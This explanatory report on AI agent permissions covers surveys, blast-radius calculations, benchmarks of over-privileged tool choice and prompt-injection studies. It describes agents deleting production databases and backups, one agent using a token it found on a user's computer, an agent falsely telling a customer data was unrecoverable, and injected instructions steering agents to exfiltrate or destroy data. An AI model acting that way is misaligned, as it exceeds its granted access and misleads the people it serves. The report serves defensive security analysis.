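| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174% because many organisations use more than one arrangement. Each share is the percentage of organisations that use an arrangement somewhere, not the percentage of agents. A company with one agent on a shared account and 200 with their own identities would count once in each of those two rows. The data therefore don't support the survey's heading that "most AI agents" borrow an identity.

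On a separate question about how an agent's access is typically determined, 25% of respondents chose predefined rules or automation logic, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, 18% the agent's own permissions and 11% a shared account. Another 4% said that nobody explicitly limits the access, and 16% were unsure. Shared accounts and dedicated identities both look much less dominant on this measure. The 23% is probably the best available estimate of how often a user's own excess permissions matter most.

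Neither question separates users from builders, so the survey doesn't show how common the Copilot Studio arrangement is. It also has no category for credentials that an agent finds on a computer, and respondents might not know about those anyway.

Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even if the 228 respondents were a random sample, the 43% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The survey shows that all of these arrangements are in ordinary use, but it isn't reliable enough to rank them closely. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) reports another Cloud Security Alliance survey, also paid for by a seller of identity software, in which 44% of respondents relied on static keys for their agents and only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their running agents.

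### Tracing one agent's authority

Organisations may overestimate how much they know about their own agents. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. It is safer to trace an agent's access directly:

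1. List the agent's tools and any other means it has of acting, such as running commands, controlling a browser or calling another agent.
2. Find out whose account each one uses. Have two people ask the agent to do the same harmless thing, then look at the log of the system it acted on. If the same name appears both times, the agent isn't using their accounts.
3. Write down everything that account can do, with wildcards expanded, and cross out whatever the token's scope excludes.
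4. Cross out operations that no tool offers, but only if the agent has no way to read the credential and use it directly.
5. Search the computer where the agent runs for tokens, keys and logged-in sessions, using the same account as the agent. Treat each one as another route and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Trace any agent that this one can call, and add its authority to the total.
7. Put the routes together and look for dangerous combinations. One tool that reads private files and another that sends email can leak data between them, even if each looks safe alone.
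8. List everyone who can give the agent instructions or write text that it will read, including customers and strangers. Anything the agent can do that they can't is something they might get it to do for them.
9. Use a dummy record to test an important operation that the agent should be unable to perform. If it succeeds, the trace has missed a route or one of the layers isn't enforcing its limit.

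## Calculating what a compromised agent could damage

An agent's blast radius is the damage it could do if an attacker took control of it or it made a bad decision. The calculation starts with the agent's effective authority, which the trace in the previous section lists, and adds anything else the agent could gain access to using that authority. It then weights actions by how dangerous they are and accounts for how soon people would notice the damage and how much of it they could repair. Some of these inputs come directly from an organisation's systems, but others are guesses that can change the result a great deal.

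Definitions of "blast radius" vary. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), researchers who model permissions as a graph count every resource that someone can access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates an agent's "reachable surface" from its "effective blast radius", which is the harm still possible with security controls in place. Calculating reach before harm helps because reach is much easier to measure.

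### The account manager

In a hypothetical company, an account manager holds 100 permissions. Her AI agent signs in to her account with a token that grants all of them. Its task is to draft a reply to one customer, so it needs to read the customer's message, read the customer's record and save a draft. The severity weights are 1 for reading, 2 for writing, and 3 for deleting, exporting or administering.

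| | Read | Write | Delete, export or administer | All permissions | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 150 |
| Used in 90 days | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 27 |
| Needed for the task | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The weighted total for the permissions she holds is the simplest measure of her agent's blast radius:

upper bound = Σ w(p), over every permission p that the agent can reach

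Here w(p) is the severity weight of a permission and Σ means "add up". For her agent, the sum is 60 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 150. This is an upper bound because it counts every permission as if the agent would misuse it and nobody would intervene. The total has no natural unit, so 150 means little until it is compared with the 4 that the task needs, or with the same agent's total after a change.

Permissions that the employee never uses count in full toward the damage a compromised agent could do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares them to credit that a bank has promised but a borrower hasn't yet drawn. Banks expect borrowers in trouble to draw more of this credit, and an attacker will likewise look for unused permissions. In this case, unused permissions make up 123 of the 150 points.

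### Following what the agent can reach

An agent can use some permissions to gain further access or give it to others. An agent that can read its user's email might ask another system to reset her password, open the reset email and sign in as her. An agent that can share folders could give an outsider access that continues after someone switches the agent off.

Security researchers calculate what a compromised agent could damage by drawing a graph. Each node is an account, computer or group, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can also control the second. The agent's full reach consists of the nodes it already controls and every node that can be reached from them by following arrows. The agent has the combined permissions of all these nodes.

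*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used such a graph to study attacks called identity snowball attacks. An attacker who takes over a computer can act as anyone logged in to it. If that person administers other computers, the attacker can take those over too, and then act as the people logged in there. In the paper's example, Alice is logged in to her desktop computer. She administers her laptop, and she belongs to a project group that administers a test computer. An attacker who takes over the desktop can therefore reach both other machines. If Alice is removed from the group, the attacker can no longer reach the test computer.

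The researchers built the graph for one large organisation from eight and a half days of data in March 2007. The graph had about 198,000 computers, 92,000 accounts and 4.5 million arrows. They picked 1,000 computers at random from those that people had logged in to. An attacker starting from any one of 981 of these could reach more than 1,000 others. In a separate sample of 100, the median attack reached over 700 computers within a day, even assuming that login credentials vanished immediately after use.

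The study covered a single organisation nearly two decades ago, and a path in the graph shows only that an attack is possible, since a firewall might still block it. Its more lasting lesson is that a permission that looks minor can matter a great deal because of the access it leads to. When the researchers ranked groups by their number of members and the number of computers they administered, and removed the rights of the highest-ranked ones, 503 of the 1,000 starting points could still reach more than 1,000 computers. Their own program, Heat-ray, chose changes by their effect on the whole graph and left 41 such starting points after ten rounds.

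A graph that includes agents needs a few extra arrows, starting with one from each agent to every agent it can call. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that reach can't grow along a chain of agents if software outside the model limits each agent to part of the previous agent's authority and carries forward the total damage budget already used. Without such a limit, delegation may add authority. The graph also needs an arrow from an agent that can write a document to any agent that might read and obey it. This arrow is less certain because the second agent might ignore the text.

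The graph also goes out of date. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) studied how the permissions of software accounts changed in a large Azure installation and found persistent patterns of escalation that a single snapshot would miss. An organisation that calculates an agent's reach only once, before deployment, may therefore miss access that the agent's account gains later.

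The total for the account manager's agent stays at 150 under the simplifying assumption that none of her permissions opens another account. If the agent could use a password-reset email to get into a billing account with 20 write permissions and five permissions of the most dangerous kind, the total would rise by 55, to 205. The permission to read email, which would make this access possible, would still have a weight of only 1.

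### Choosing the weights

A damage estimate based only on which resources an agent can reach treats viewing a customer list the same as deleting it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) measures blast radius by the distance between resources in a graph, and acknowledges that its measure has this limitation. Weighting actions by severity fixes the problem, but someone has to choose the weights.

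Published weights differ. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses 0 for reading, 1 for changes that people can reverse and 4 for actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or move money. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The table applies these and three other sets of weights to the account manager.

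| Weights (read, write, most dangerous) | Held | Used in 90 days | Needed for the task | Share of the held total from the ten most dangerous permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 20 | 3 | 10% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 150 | 27 | 4 | 20% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 70 | 9 | 1 | 57% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 240 | 38 | 5 | 38% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 1,360 | 164 | 12 | 74% |

Whichever weights are chosen, the permissions she used make up between 12% and 20% of the total, and the task needs 3% or less. The weights matter much more for deciding what to remove first. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, removing 30 of her read permissions lowers the total as much as removing all ten of the most dangerous ones. Few security teams would consider those equally good. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, removing the ten most dangerous permissions lowers the total about 33 times as much as removing the 30 read permissions.

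Iyer and Babu argue that the exact value of the top weight doesn't matter as long as it is well above the middle one. Their reasoning fits how they use the weights, which is to help an agent choose between a safe and a dangerous route to its goal. They also scale the weights by a second number, so adjusting that number can cancel a change in the weights. A sum over 100 permissions has no second number, so changing any weight changes the total.

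The disagreement over read permissions is harder to resolve. Iyer and Babu give them no weight, while Noyan places permission to read a database in the highest of three tiers. Both choices are defensible. Reading changes nothing in the system, but a single query might reveal every customer's bank details, and that disclosure can't be undone. Parkinson and colleagues keep the low weight and handle confidentiality separately by labelling data as sensitive. That seems better, provided someone does label the data.

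The total doesn't show the worst thing the agent could do, so that is also worth writing down. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. For example, an agent with 150 read permissions and no others has the same total as the account manager's, but it can't delete anything.

### Combinations of permissions

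Summing the risk of each permission treats them as if the agent used each one alone, but an agent that can both read private files and send email can leak the files. Muruaga points out that the leak would not exceed any individual permission, so a system that checks one request at a time will allow it.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. The external channel is easy to overlook, because an agent that can load an image from the web, or merely show its user a link, can hide stolen data in the URL.

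The account manager's agent needs only 4 points of authority for its task, but even those could include the whole set. The customer's message is untrusted, and the customer's record is private. If the one write permission lets the agent send its reply instead of saving a draft, it also has an outward channel. Saving a draft is safer, but only if the account manager reads it carefully, because the customer who receives the reply may be the attacker. OpenAI, discussing a very similar agent, warns that approval before sending doesn't undo the reading of sensitive records or prevent a leak by another permitted route.

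Willison's three conditions describe theft. They don't cover the support worker's agent from the beginning, which reads a malicious ticket and empties the customer table without sending anything to anyone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes cases like this by widening two of the conditions. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
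- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that reads email, searches its user's inbox and sends replies. Its developers could let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or have a person approve what it sends to untrusted recipients. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. An agent that deletes a production environment through bad judgement, as Kiro reportedly did, may have read nothing untrustworthy. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

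A set of 100 permissions contains 161,700 different groups of three, too many to check by hand, but labeling each permission by what it allows makes the job manageable. Suppose 20 of the account manager's permissions reveal private data, five others bring in text from outsiders, and another four can send something out. These form 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 groups with one permission of each kind. Removing the four that can send something out eliminates all 400 groups, even though those four might contribute only 8 points to her total of 150.

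One could add points for each dangerous combination. Parkinson and colleagues do something similar when they price an agent's access requests. They multiply the price by 1.5 if the agent's session already has one of the three properties and by 3 if it has two, and they refuse to grant the third. A property counts for the rest of the session even after the agent gives up the permission, because the agent still has what it read. However, the multipliers are meant to discourage requests, and nobody has shown that they predict damage. A simpler method is to note beside the total whether the agent has all three properties.

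### Records, detection and recovery

So far, permission to read one customer's record has counted the same as permission to read everybody's. To estimate damage, each permission needs a volume as well as a weight:

damage from one compromise = Σ w(p) × n(p) × (1 − r(p))

n(p) = the smaller of N(p) and s(p) × t

N(p) is the number of records within reach and s(p) is the number the agent can process per minute. The time t runs from the start of the attack until someone stops it, and r(p) is the share of the harm that people can undo. The sum should cover only the permissions that a particular attack would use, because adding up all 100 would count the same customer's loss many times.

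The number of records an agent can reach can matter more than the number of permissions it has. Suppose the company has 5,000 customers and the account manager looks after 40 of them. If an agent has all 100 of her permissions but can reach only her customers, the upper bound on damage is 150 × 40 = 6,000. If it has only the three permissions the task needs but can reach every customer, the upper bound is 4 × 5,000 = 20,000. An organisation that reduced permissions without considering records would choose the second agent, despite its larger upper bound.

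Now suppose the agent has access to all 5,000 customers and can process 50 records a minute. An attacker gets it to export or delete the records. Nobody can recall exported data, so r is 0. The company can restore 90% of deleted data from backups, unless the agent can delete the backups too.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Records affected | Damage from exporting | Damage from deleting, backups safe | Damage from deleting, backups gone |
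|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 500 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 1 hour | 3,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 1 day | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 |

The damage stops growing after 100 minutes, when the agent has been through every record. Cutting detection time from a day to three hours therefore makes no difference, but cutting it to ten minutes reduces the damage by 90%. A rate limit also depends on timely detection. At five records a minute, the agent could export only 300 in an hour, but it would still finish within 17 hours if nobody noticed. The limit doesn't help against a single command that exports or deletes the whole table.

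The backups make a tenfold difference, so it is worth testing whether the agent can reach them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the agent's credential worked on both the main system and the recovery system. Backups protect against an agent only if it cannot reach them or delete them indirectly.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate recovery by multiplying the chance of detecting the harm in time by the chance of repairing it once detected. If these are 80% and 90%, recovery is 72%, and 28% of the harm remains. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, recommend using a pessimistic figure instead of an average. In their simulation of 50 purchasing agents, the average loss after recovery was 25% of a purchase's value, but their system set aside 52%, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases.

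In the same simulation, late detection increased losses. An automatic cut-off stopped every agent once losses reached a set limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the cut-off detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when detection was delayed by 50 time steps. These agents all reacted to the same price alert, and compromises may likewise affect several agents at once. If 20 account managers use the same agent and one attacker writes to all of them, their agents could together export the 5,000 records in five minutes instead of 100. The company would have far less time to react, although each agent's blast radius would be the same.

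### The chance of compromise

Multiplying by a probability turns the damage from one compromise into an expected value:

expected damage = P × damage from one compromise

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

P is the chance of at least one compromise in a period, h is the chance that any single task leads to one, and T is the number of tasks. Nagaraj and Lee, researchers at the US Federal Reserve, use this formula for the steps within one session. They adapted their approach from how banks estimate loan losses. Under the formula, doubling the number of steps gives slightly less than double the probability, although they write that it raises the probability "super-linearly". With h at 0.1%, for example, the probability is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200.

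Nobody knows h. If the account manager's agent drafts 20 replies a day on 250 working days, T is 5,000 a year.

| Chance of compromise per reply | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected damage, if each compromise does 9,000 points of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | about 440 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | about 3,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | about 8,900 |

The figure in the last row is too low because the formula counts only one compromise a year, and at that rate the company should expect about five. Past incidents are a poor guide to which row is right because attackers change their methods. The formula also requires the tasks to be independent, and they aren't, because an attacker who finds a message that works will send it again.

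Multiplying the average chance of a harmful action by the average damage it would do is also a mistake, because an attack makes a harmful action more likely and can widen the agent's reach and delay detection. Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks are ordinary, with a 1% chance of a harmful action that would affect ten records. The other 10% involve an attack, with a 50% chance of a harmful action that would affect 1,000. The average chance is 5.9% and the average number of records is 109, which multiply to about six records per task. Calculating each group's contribution separately and adding them gives the correct figure, about 50. The gap is smaller in Nagaraj and Lee's example, where the true expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the averages. They chose the inputs for illustration, so 2.1 isn't a general correction factor.

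When comparing ways to limit the same agent, it is often best to leave P out and say so. The result is the damage *if* the agent is compromised. Muruaga does this in testing by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. P is needed when comparing agents that differ in how exposed they are. An agent that reads strangers' email all day is a greater concern than one with the same permissions that reads only the company's own price list.

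### Authority-time

The upper bound describes one moment. It doesn't distinguish an agent that holds dangerous permissions for five minutes from one that holds them all year. Authority-time adds the duration:

authority-time = Σ w(p) × (time for which the agent holds p)

The account manager's agent holds its 150 points around the clock, or 150 × 24 = 3,600 point-hours a day. If its 20 replies take six minutes each, it needs 4 points for two hours, or 8 point-hours. By this measure it has 450 times the access it needs, compared with 37.5 times by the upper bound alone. Parkinson and colleagues count only the authority that an agent acquires above its permanent baseline. Here the permanent access is the problem, so the calculation has to include all of it.

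Authority-time suits some threats better than others. Someone who steals the agent's token may try to use it at any hour, so halving the hours the token works roughly halves the opportunity. A malicious email, however, takes effect when the agent reads it, which is when the agent has its permissions. Shorter access does little against this attack unless the agent also has fewer permissions while it works.

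Two agents can also use the same amount of authority-time but pose very different dangers. An agent that holds all 150 points for two minutes uses 5 point-hours, as does one that holds five read permissions for an hour, but the first has enough time to delete a customer table. Parkinson and colleagues say their own limit on authority-time "limits exposure rather than harm". They recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use.

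### Which inputs are measured

The account manager's figures are all invented. An organisation that repeats the calculation for a real agent can measure about half of the inputs.

| Input | Source | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held and used | Account settings, token scopes and activity logs | Measured |
| Records within reach | Counts from each system | Measured |
| Speed | A test run, or the limits that each system enforces | Measured |
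| Permissions the task needs | Trial runs, checked by someone who knows the work | Partly judged |
| Further reach | The graph of accounts and credentials | Measured, but misses any arrow that nobody has listed |
| Share recovered | A practice restore for deletions; zero for disclosure | Measured only if someone has practised |
| Severity weights | The people who would bear the loss | Judged |
| Time until someone stops the agent | A drill at best | Usually a guess |
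| Chance of compromise | No reliable source | Guess |

A drill can improve the estimate of detection time. The security team gives a test agent a harmless but forbidden job, such as exporting dummy customer records on a Saturday night, and measures how long someone takes to stop it. Staff who know about the drill will probably respond faster than usual, so the measured time is likely to be too short.

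It helps to run the calculation with a low and a high value for each remaining guess. If the same way of limiting the agent ranks first with both values, the choice doesn't depend on that guess. If the ranking changes, the organisation knows which input to investigate before it spends money.

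## Do agents use access that people leave idle?

An agent's blast radius includes what it could do with access its user has left idle. Most people who warn about over-permissioned agents go further and predict that an agent will use that access. In laboratory tests, which provide the best evidence, agents mostly leave powerful tools alone until a weaker tool fails or an attacker gives them instructions.

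### Tool choice without an attacker

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pick more powerful tools than their tasks need. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios. Each gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard, and the other three have more power than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. A standard tool makes the change through the HR system, with its usual checks and audit log. A stronger tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks.

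The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a notice that the system is down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The researchers classed a run as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before it had tried all three standard ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

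Most of these choices followed a failure. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. It switched to one after trying one standard tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. A later study ran three small models without any errors, and they used a stronger tool in 6% to 13% of scenarios. An agent choosing at random would do so half the time, so even these models preferred the standard tools when those tools worked.

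The results also varied with the kind of extra power. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, was over-privileged in 45.7% of the scenarios where the stronger tools skipped a safety check and 42.4% of those where they used administrator rights. The rate was 13.1% where they affected more people or systems than the user had asked for.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce its over-privileged choices. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful actions fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

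ToolPrivBench covers only idle permissions that offer another way to finish the job. The support worker's right to delete the customer table wouldn't help an agent answer a ticket, so these results give little reason to expect the agent to use it unprompted. The test also doesn't let agents try again later, as an employee could if the HR system were down for maintenance. Yang and colleagues didn't put people through the same scenarios, so their results don't show whether agents use excess access more often than employees would.

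### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions:

- no extra information
- an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work, and to retry or try similar tools after a failure
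- a label on each tool giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10
- both the instruction and the labels
- a control in which the labels gave typical response times instead

They also corrected a weakness in the original measure, which doesn't count the use of a stronger tool once the agent has tried all three standard ones. A retry would still have worked at that point, so the follow-up also counted any use of a stronger tool within the five turns. In the table, "early use" is the original measure, and all figures are percentages of scenarios.

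| Model | Early use, no information | Early use, labels | Early use, instruction | Early use, both | Any use, no information | Any use, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 62.9 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 87.3 | 57.0 |
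| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 77.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 3.3 |

The labels lowered early use on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already had almost none. Response times had no such effect, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised early use from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because the model called at least one tool in more runs.

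Kimi K2.5 used a stronger tool early in 18% of scenarios, but it used one at some point in 87%. The labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, they cut early use by 19.3 percentage points, while late use rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario, this model had to publish an article. With no extra information, it switched to a stronger tool after one error. With the labels alone, it tried all three standard tools before switching. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

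The test favors the instruction, which advises retrying, because retrying always works here. Real failures can last longer, and an agent that can't finish with standard tools may then switch to others despite the instruction.

A lower rate of early use can also mean that the agent gets less done. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's early use from 12.9% to 3.9%, but the share of jobs it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2% because it more often called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.9% of jobs when it had no extra information. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. The study counts this as a failure, although many employers would want an employee to do the same.

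Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% early use for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. The gap suggests that the results depend on how researchers run a model as well as on the model. The follow-up ran each condition only once. It also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than the newer Sonnet 5.5, which it used to draft the labels, so its results may not hold for the newest models.

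### When an attacker gives the instructions

An attacker can use malicious text to direct an agent to a stronger tool, as the GitHub demonstration showed, instead of waiting for the agent to choose one. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* using GrantBox, a system that connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases and personal data.

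The researchers wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious instructions, each of which gave a plausible reason for the action. They paired each request with five malicious instructions picked at random, giving 500 attacks per model in each way of working. On average, the four models followed the malicious instruction in 84.8% of attacks.

Making a plan before acting helped some models. GPT-5's rate was 90.2% when it decided each step as it went and 71.2% when it planned first, but DeepSeek-v3's rose slightly with planning, from 85.8% to 87.8%. The models sometimes noticed that an action was irreversible and asked for confirmation, but attacks that aimed to destroy data still succeeded at least 72% of the time against every model, whether or not it planned first.

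These rates can't be used as h, the chance of compromise per task in the earlier formula, because every GrantBox test exposed an agent with no added defences to a carefully written attack, whereas most real tasks contain no attack. The rates do show that an organisation can't rely on a model's judgement to keep an attacker away from idle permissions.

GrantBox didn't compare agents with broad and narrow access. Narrower access would still help, because convincing text can't widen what an account or token permits. If an attacker steals the token, the model's judgement can't stop them, and the token's permissions are one of the few remaining limits.

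### Incidents in which access set the damage

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the database and the backups stored with it in one request to Railway, the hosting company. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent had found a Railway access token on the user's computer. Railway's system accepted the token as it would have from any other program.

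Removing the token's permission to delete storage would have prevented the loss, and so would keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it. Neither change would have improved the agent's judgement, and the agent could still have damaged anything it was allowed to change.

Railway later recovered the data. It also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. This kind of delay gives people time to notice and undo a deletion, which reduces the damage without narrowing anyone's access.

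Replit, whose AI agent builds software for users, had a similar incident in July 2025. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from a customer's live production database. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible (Fortune, 2025). The agent had also told the customer, Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

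Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. This would have protected the live data, but the agent could still have deleted the development copy or given the customer false information about recovery. The Stack reports that Masad also told users they could restore a whole project with one click.

The Amazon incident described earlier most closely matches the warning about idle access, because the engineer's role granted more access than expected. According to Amazon, the incident interrupted only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions.

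Amazon disputes the Financial Times report and has an interest in defending its AI tool. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to The Standard. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that Amazon treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions.

If the role had lacked permission to delete the environment, Kiro's attempt would have failed. But if the assigned changes required that permission, narrower access would have helped less. Amazon has since required a colleague to review production access, which can work even when someone needs dangerous permissions.

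Excess access reached the agents in these incidents in different ways. Reviewing the permissions in the engineer's role might have prevented the Amazon incident. A similar review would have been less likely to help PocketOS, where the problem was a token left on a computer, or Replit, where the problem was the platform's design. These incidents can't show how often agents misuse access, because an agent that leaves its excess permissions unused doesn't make the news.

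### Do over-permissioned agents lead to more incidents?

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) found that 76% of organisations with "over-privileged" AI systems had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those whose systems had appropriate access. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to infrastructure, paid a research firm to interview 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone in December 2025. Their organisations ranged from 500 to more than 10,000 employees.

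Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Teleport doesn't give the size of the two groups, but 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same task. If that split defines the groups, they contain about 144 and 61 organisations, and the gap is 59 percentage points, give or take 12. The split also implies an overall incident rate of 58%, close to the 59% Teleport reports.

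That overall rate combines the 35% of organisations with confirmed incidents and the 24% with suspected but unproven ones. Teleport doesn't break these figures down by group, so the gap in confirmed incidents alone could be smaller or larger.

Organisations that use AI more may both give it more access and have more incidents. In Teleport's data, organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, perhaps because the confident ones had deployed more AI. Incident rates also ranged from 36% to 84% across industries.

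However, a single outside factor could explain the whole 4.5-fold difference only if it raised the incident rate by a factor of at least 4.5 and was at least 4.5 times as common among organisations with over-privileged AI as among other organisations. Confidence is associated with a 2.2-fold difference and industry with at most a 2.3-fold one, so neither could explain the result alone, though several factors together might.

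A more serious problem is that the same person described both the organisation's incidents and its AI systems' access. A security team investigating an incident may discover that an agent had too much access, while a team that has had no incident may never check. This would create a link between excess access and incidents in the survey even if excess access did not make incidents more likely. Teleport (2026) nevertheless says in its press release that over-privileged AI systems "drive" higher incident rates.

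Teleport's survey question also doesn't match its conclusion. The published question compares an AI system's access with that of a person doing the same task. An agent that inherits all of the support worker's permissions, including her forgotten right to delete, has the same access as she does, so it wouldn't count as having more. The survey may therefore have put some agents with inherited excess permissions in the low-incident group, which makes its result weak evidence about the danger of idle employee permissions in particular.

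Another survey gives reason to doubt what organisations say about their agents' access. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in a survey sponsored by Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access.

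In the same survey, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. That figure includes near misses, and only 29% reported a measurable impact. Cequence presents such incidents as a result of the gap between confidence and practice, but comparing the percentage that enforce least privilege with the percentage that saw an agent exceed its scope doesn't establish a link. Both percentages could be the same whether none or all of the organisations that enforce least privilege had seen an agent do so.

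Incident rates also vary between surveys. One Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 47% of organisations had experienced a security incident involving an agent, while another found that 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year.

A company that runs many similar agents could get better evidence than any of these surveys provides. It could narrow the access of a randomly chosen half, leave the other half unchanged, and count both forbidden attempts and harmful actions in the activity logs. With random assignment, people would use the two halves about equally heavily, and counts from the logs would not depend on anyone's memory or suspicions.

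## Cleaning up user permissions with role mining

Role mining uses software to derive roles from records of who holds which permissions. Companies mostly use it to replace thousands of individual grants with a manageable list of roles. The alternative is to study each job and define its role by hand, which *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems* (Ene, Horne and colleagues, 2008) describes as labour-intensive and costly.

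Standard role mining reproduces everyone's existing access exactly, so a support worker with a forgotten right to delete customer records keeps it. Other versions can remove such excess permissions, but they may also remove ones that people need.

### The role mining problem

Suppose a company has five employees and six permissions. Ana and Ben answer customers' questions, Dev and Eli handle billing, and Cara does both jobs. A 1 means the employee holds the permission.

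| | View customers | Edit customers | Delete customers | View invoices | Issue refunds | Export invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ana got her delete permission for a data clean-up that ended years ago. Eli exports the invoices for the auditors every December. Each holds one permission that nobody else has, but only Eli still needs his.

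This table is a user-permission matrix. According to Ene and colleagues, Vaidya, Atluri and Guo formally defined the role mining problem in 2007. The task is to split the matrix into two others, one listing each user's roles and the other listing each role's permissions. Together they must give back the original matrix, using as few roles as possible. *Constrained Role Mining* (2012) gives the rule for combining them, which mathematicians call a Boolean product:

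UPA[i][j] = (URA[i][1] ∧ RPA[1][j]) ∨ … ∨ (URA[i][k] ∧ RPA[k][j])

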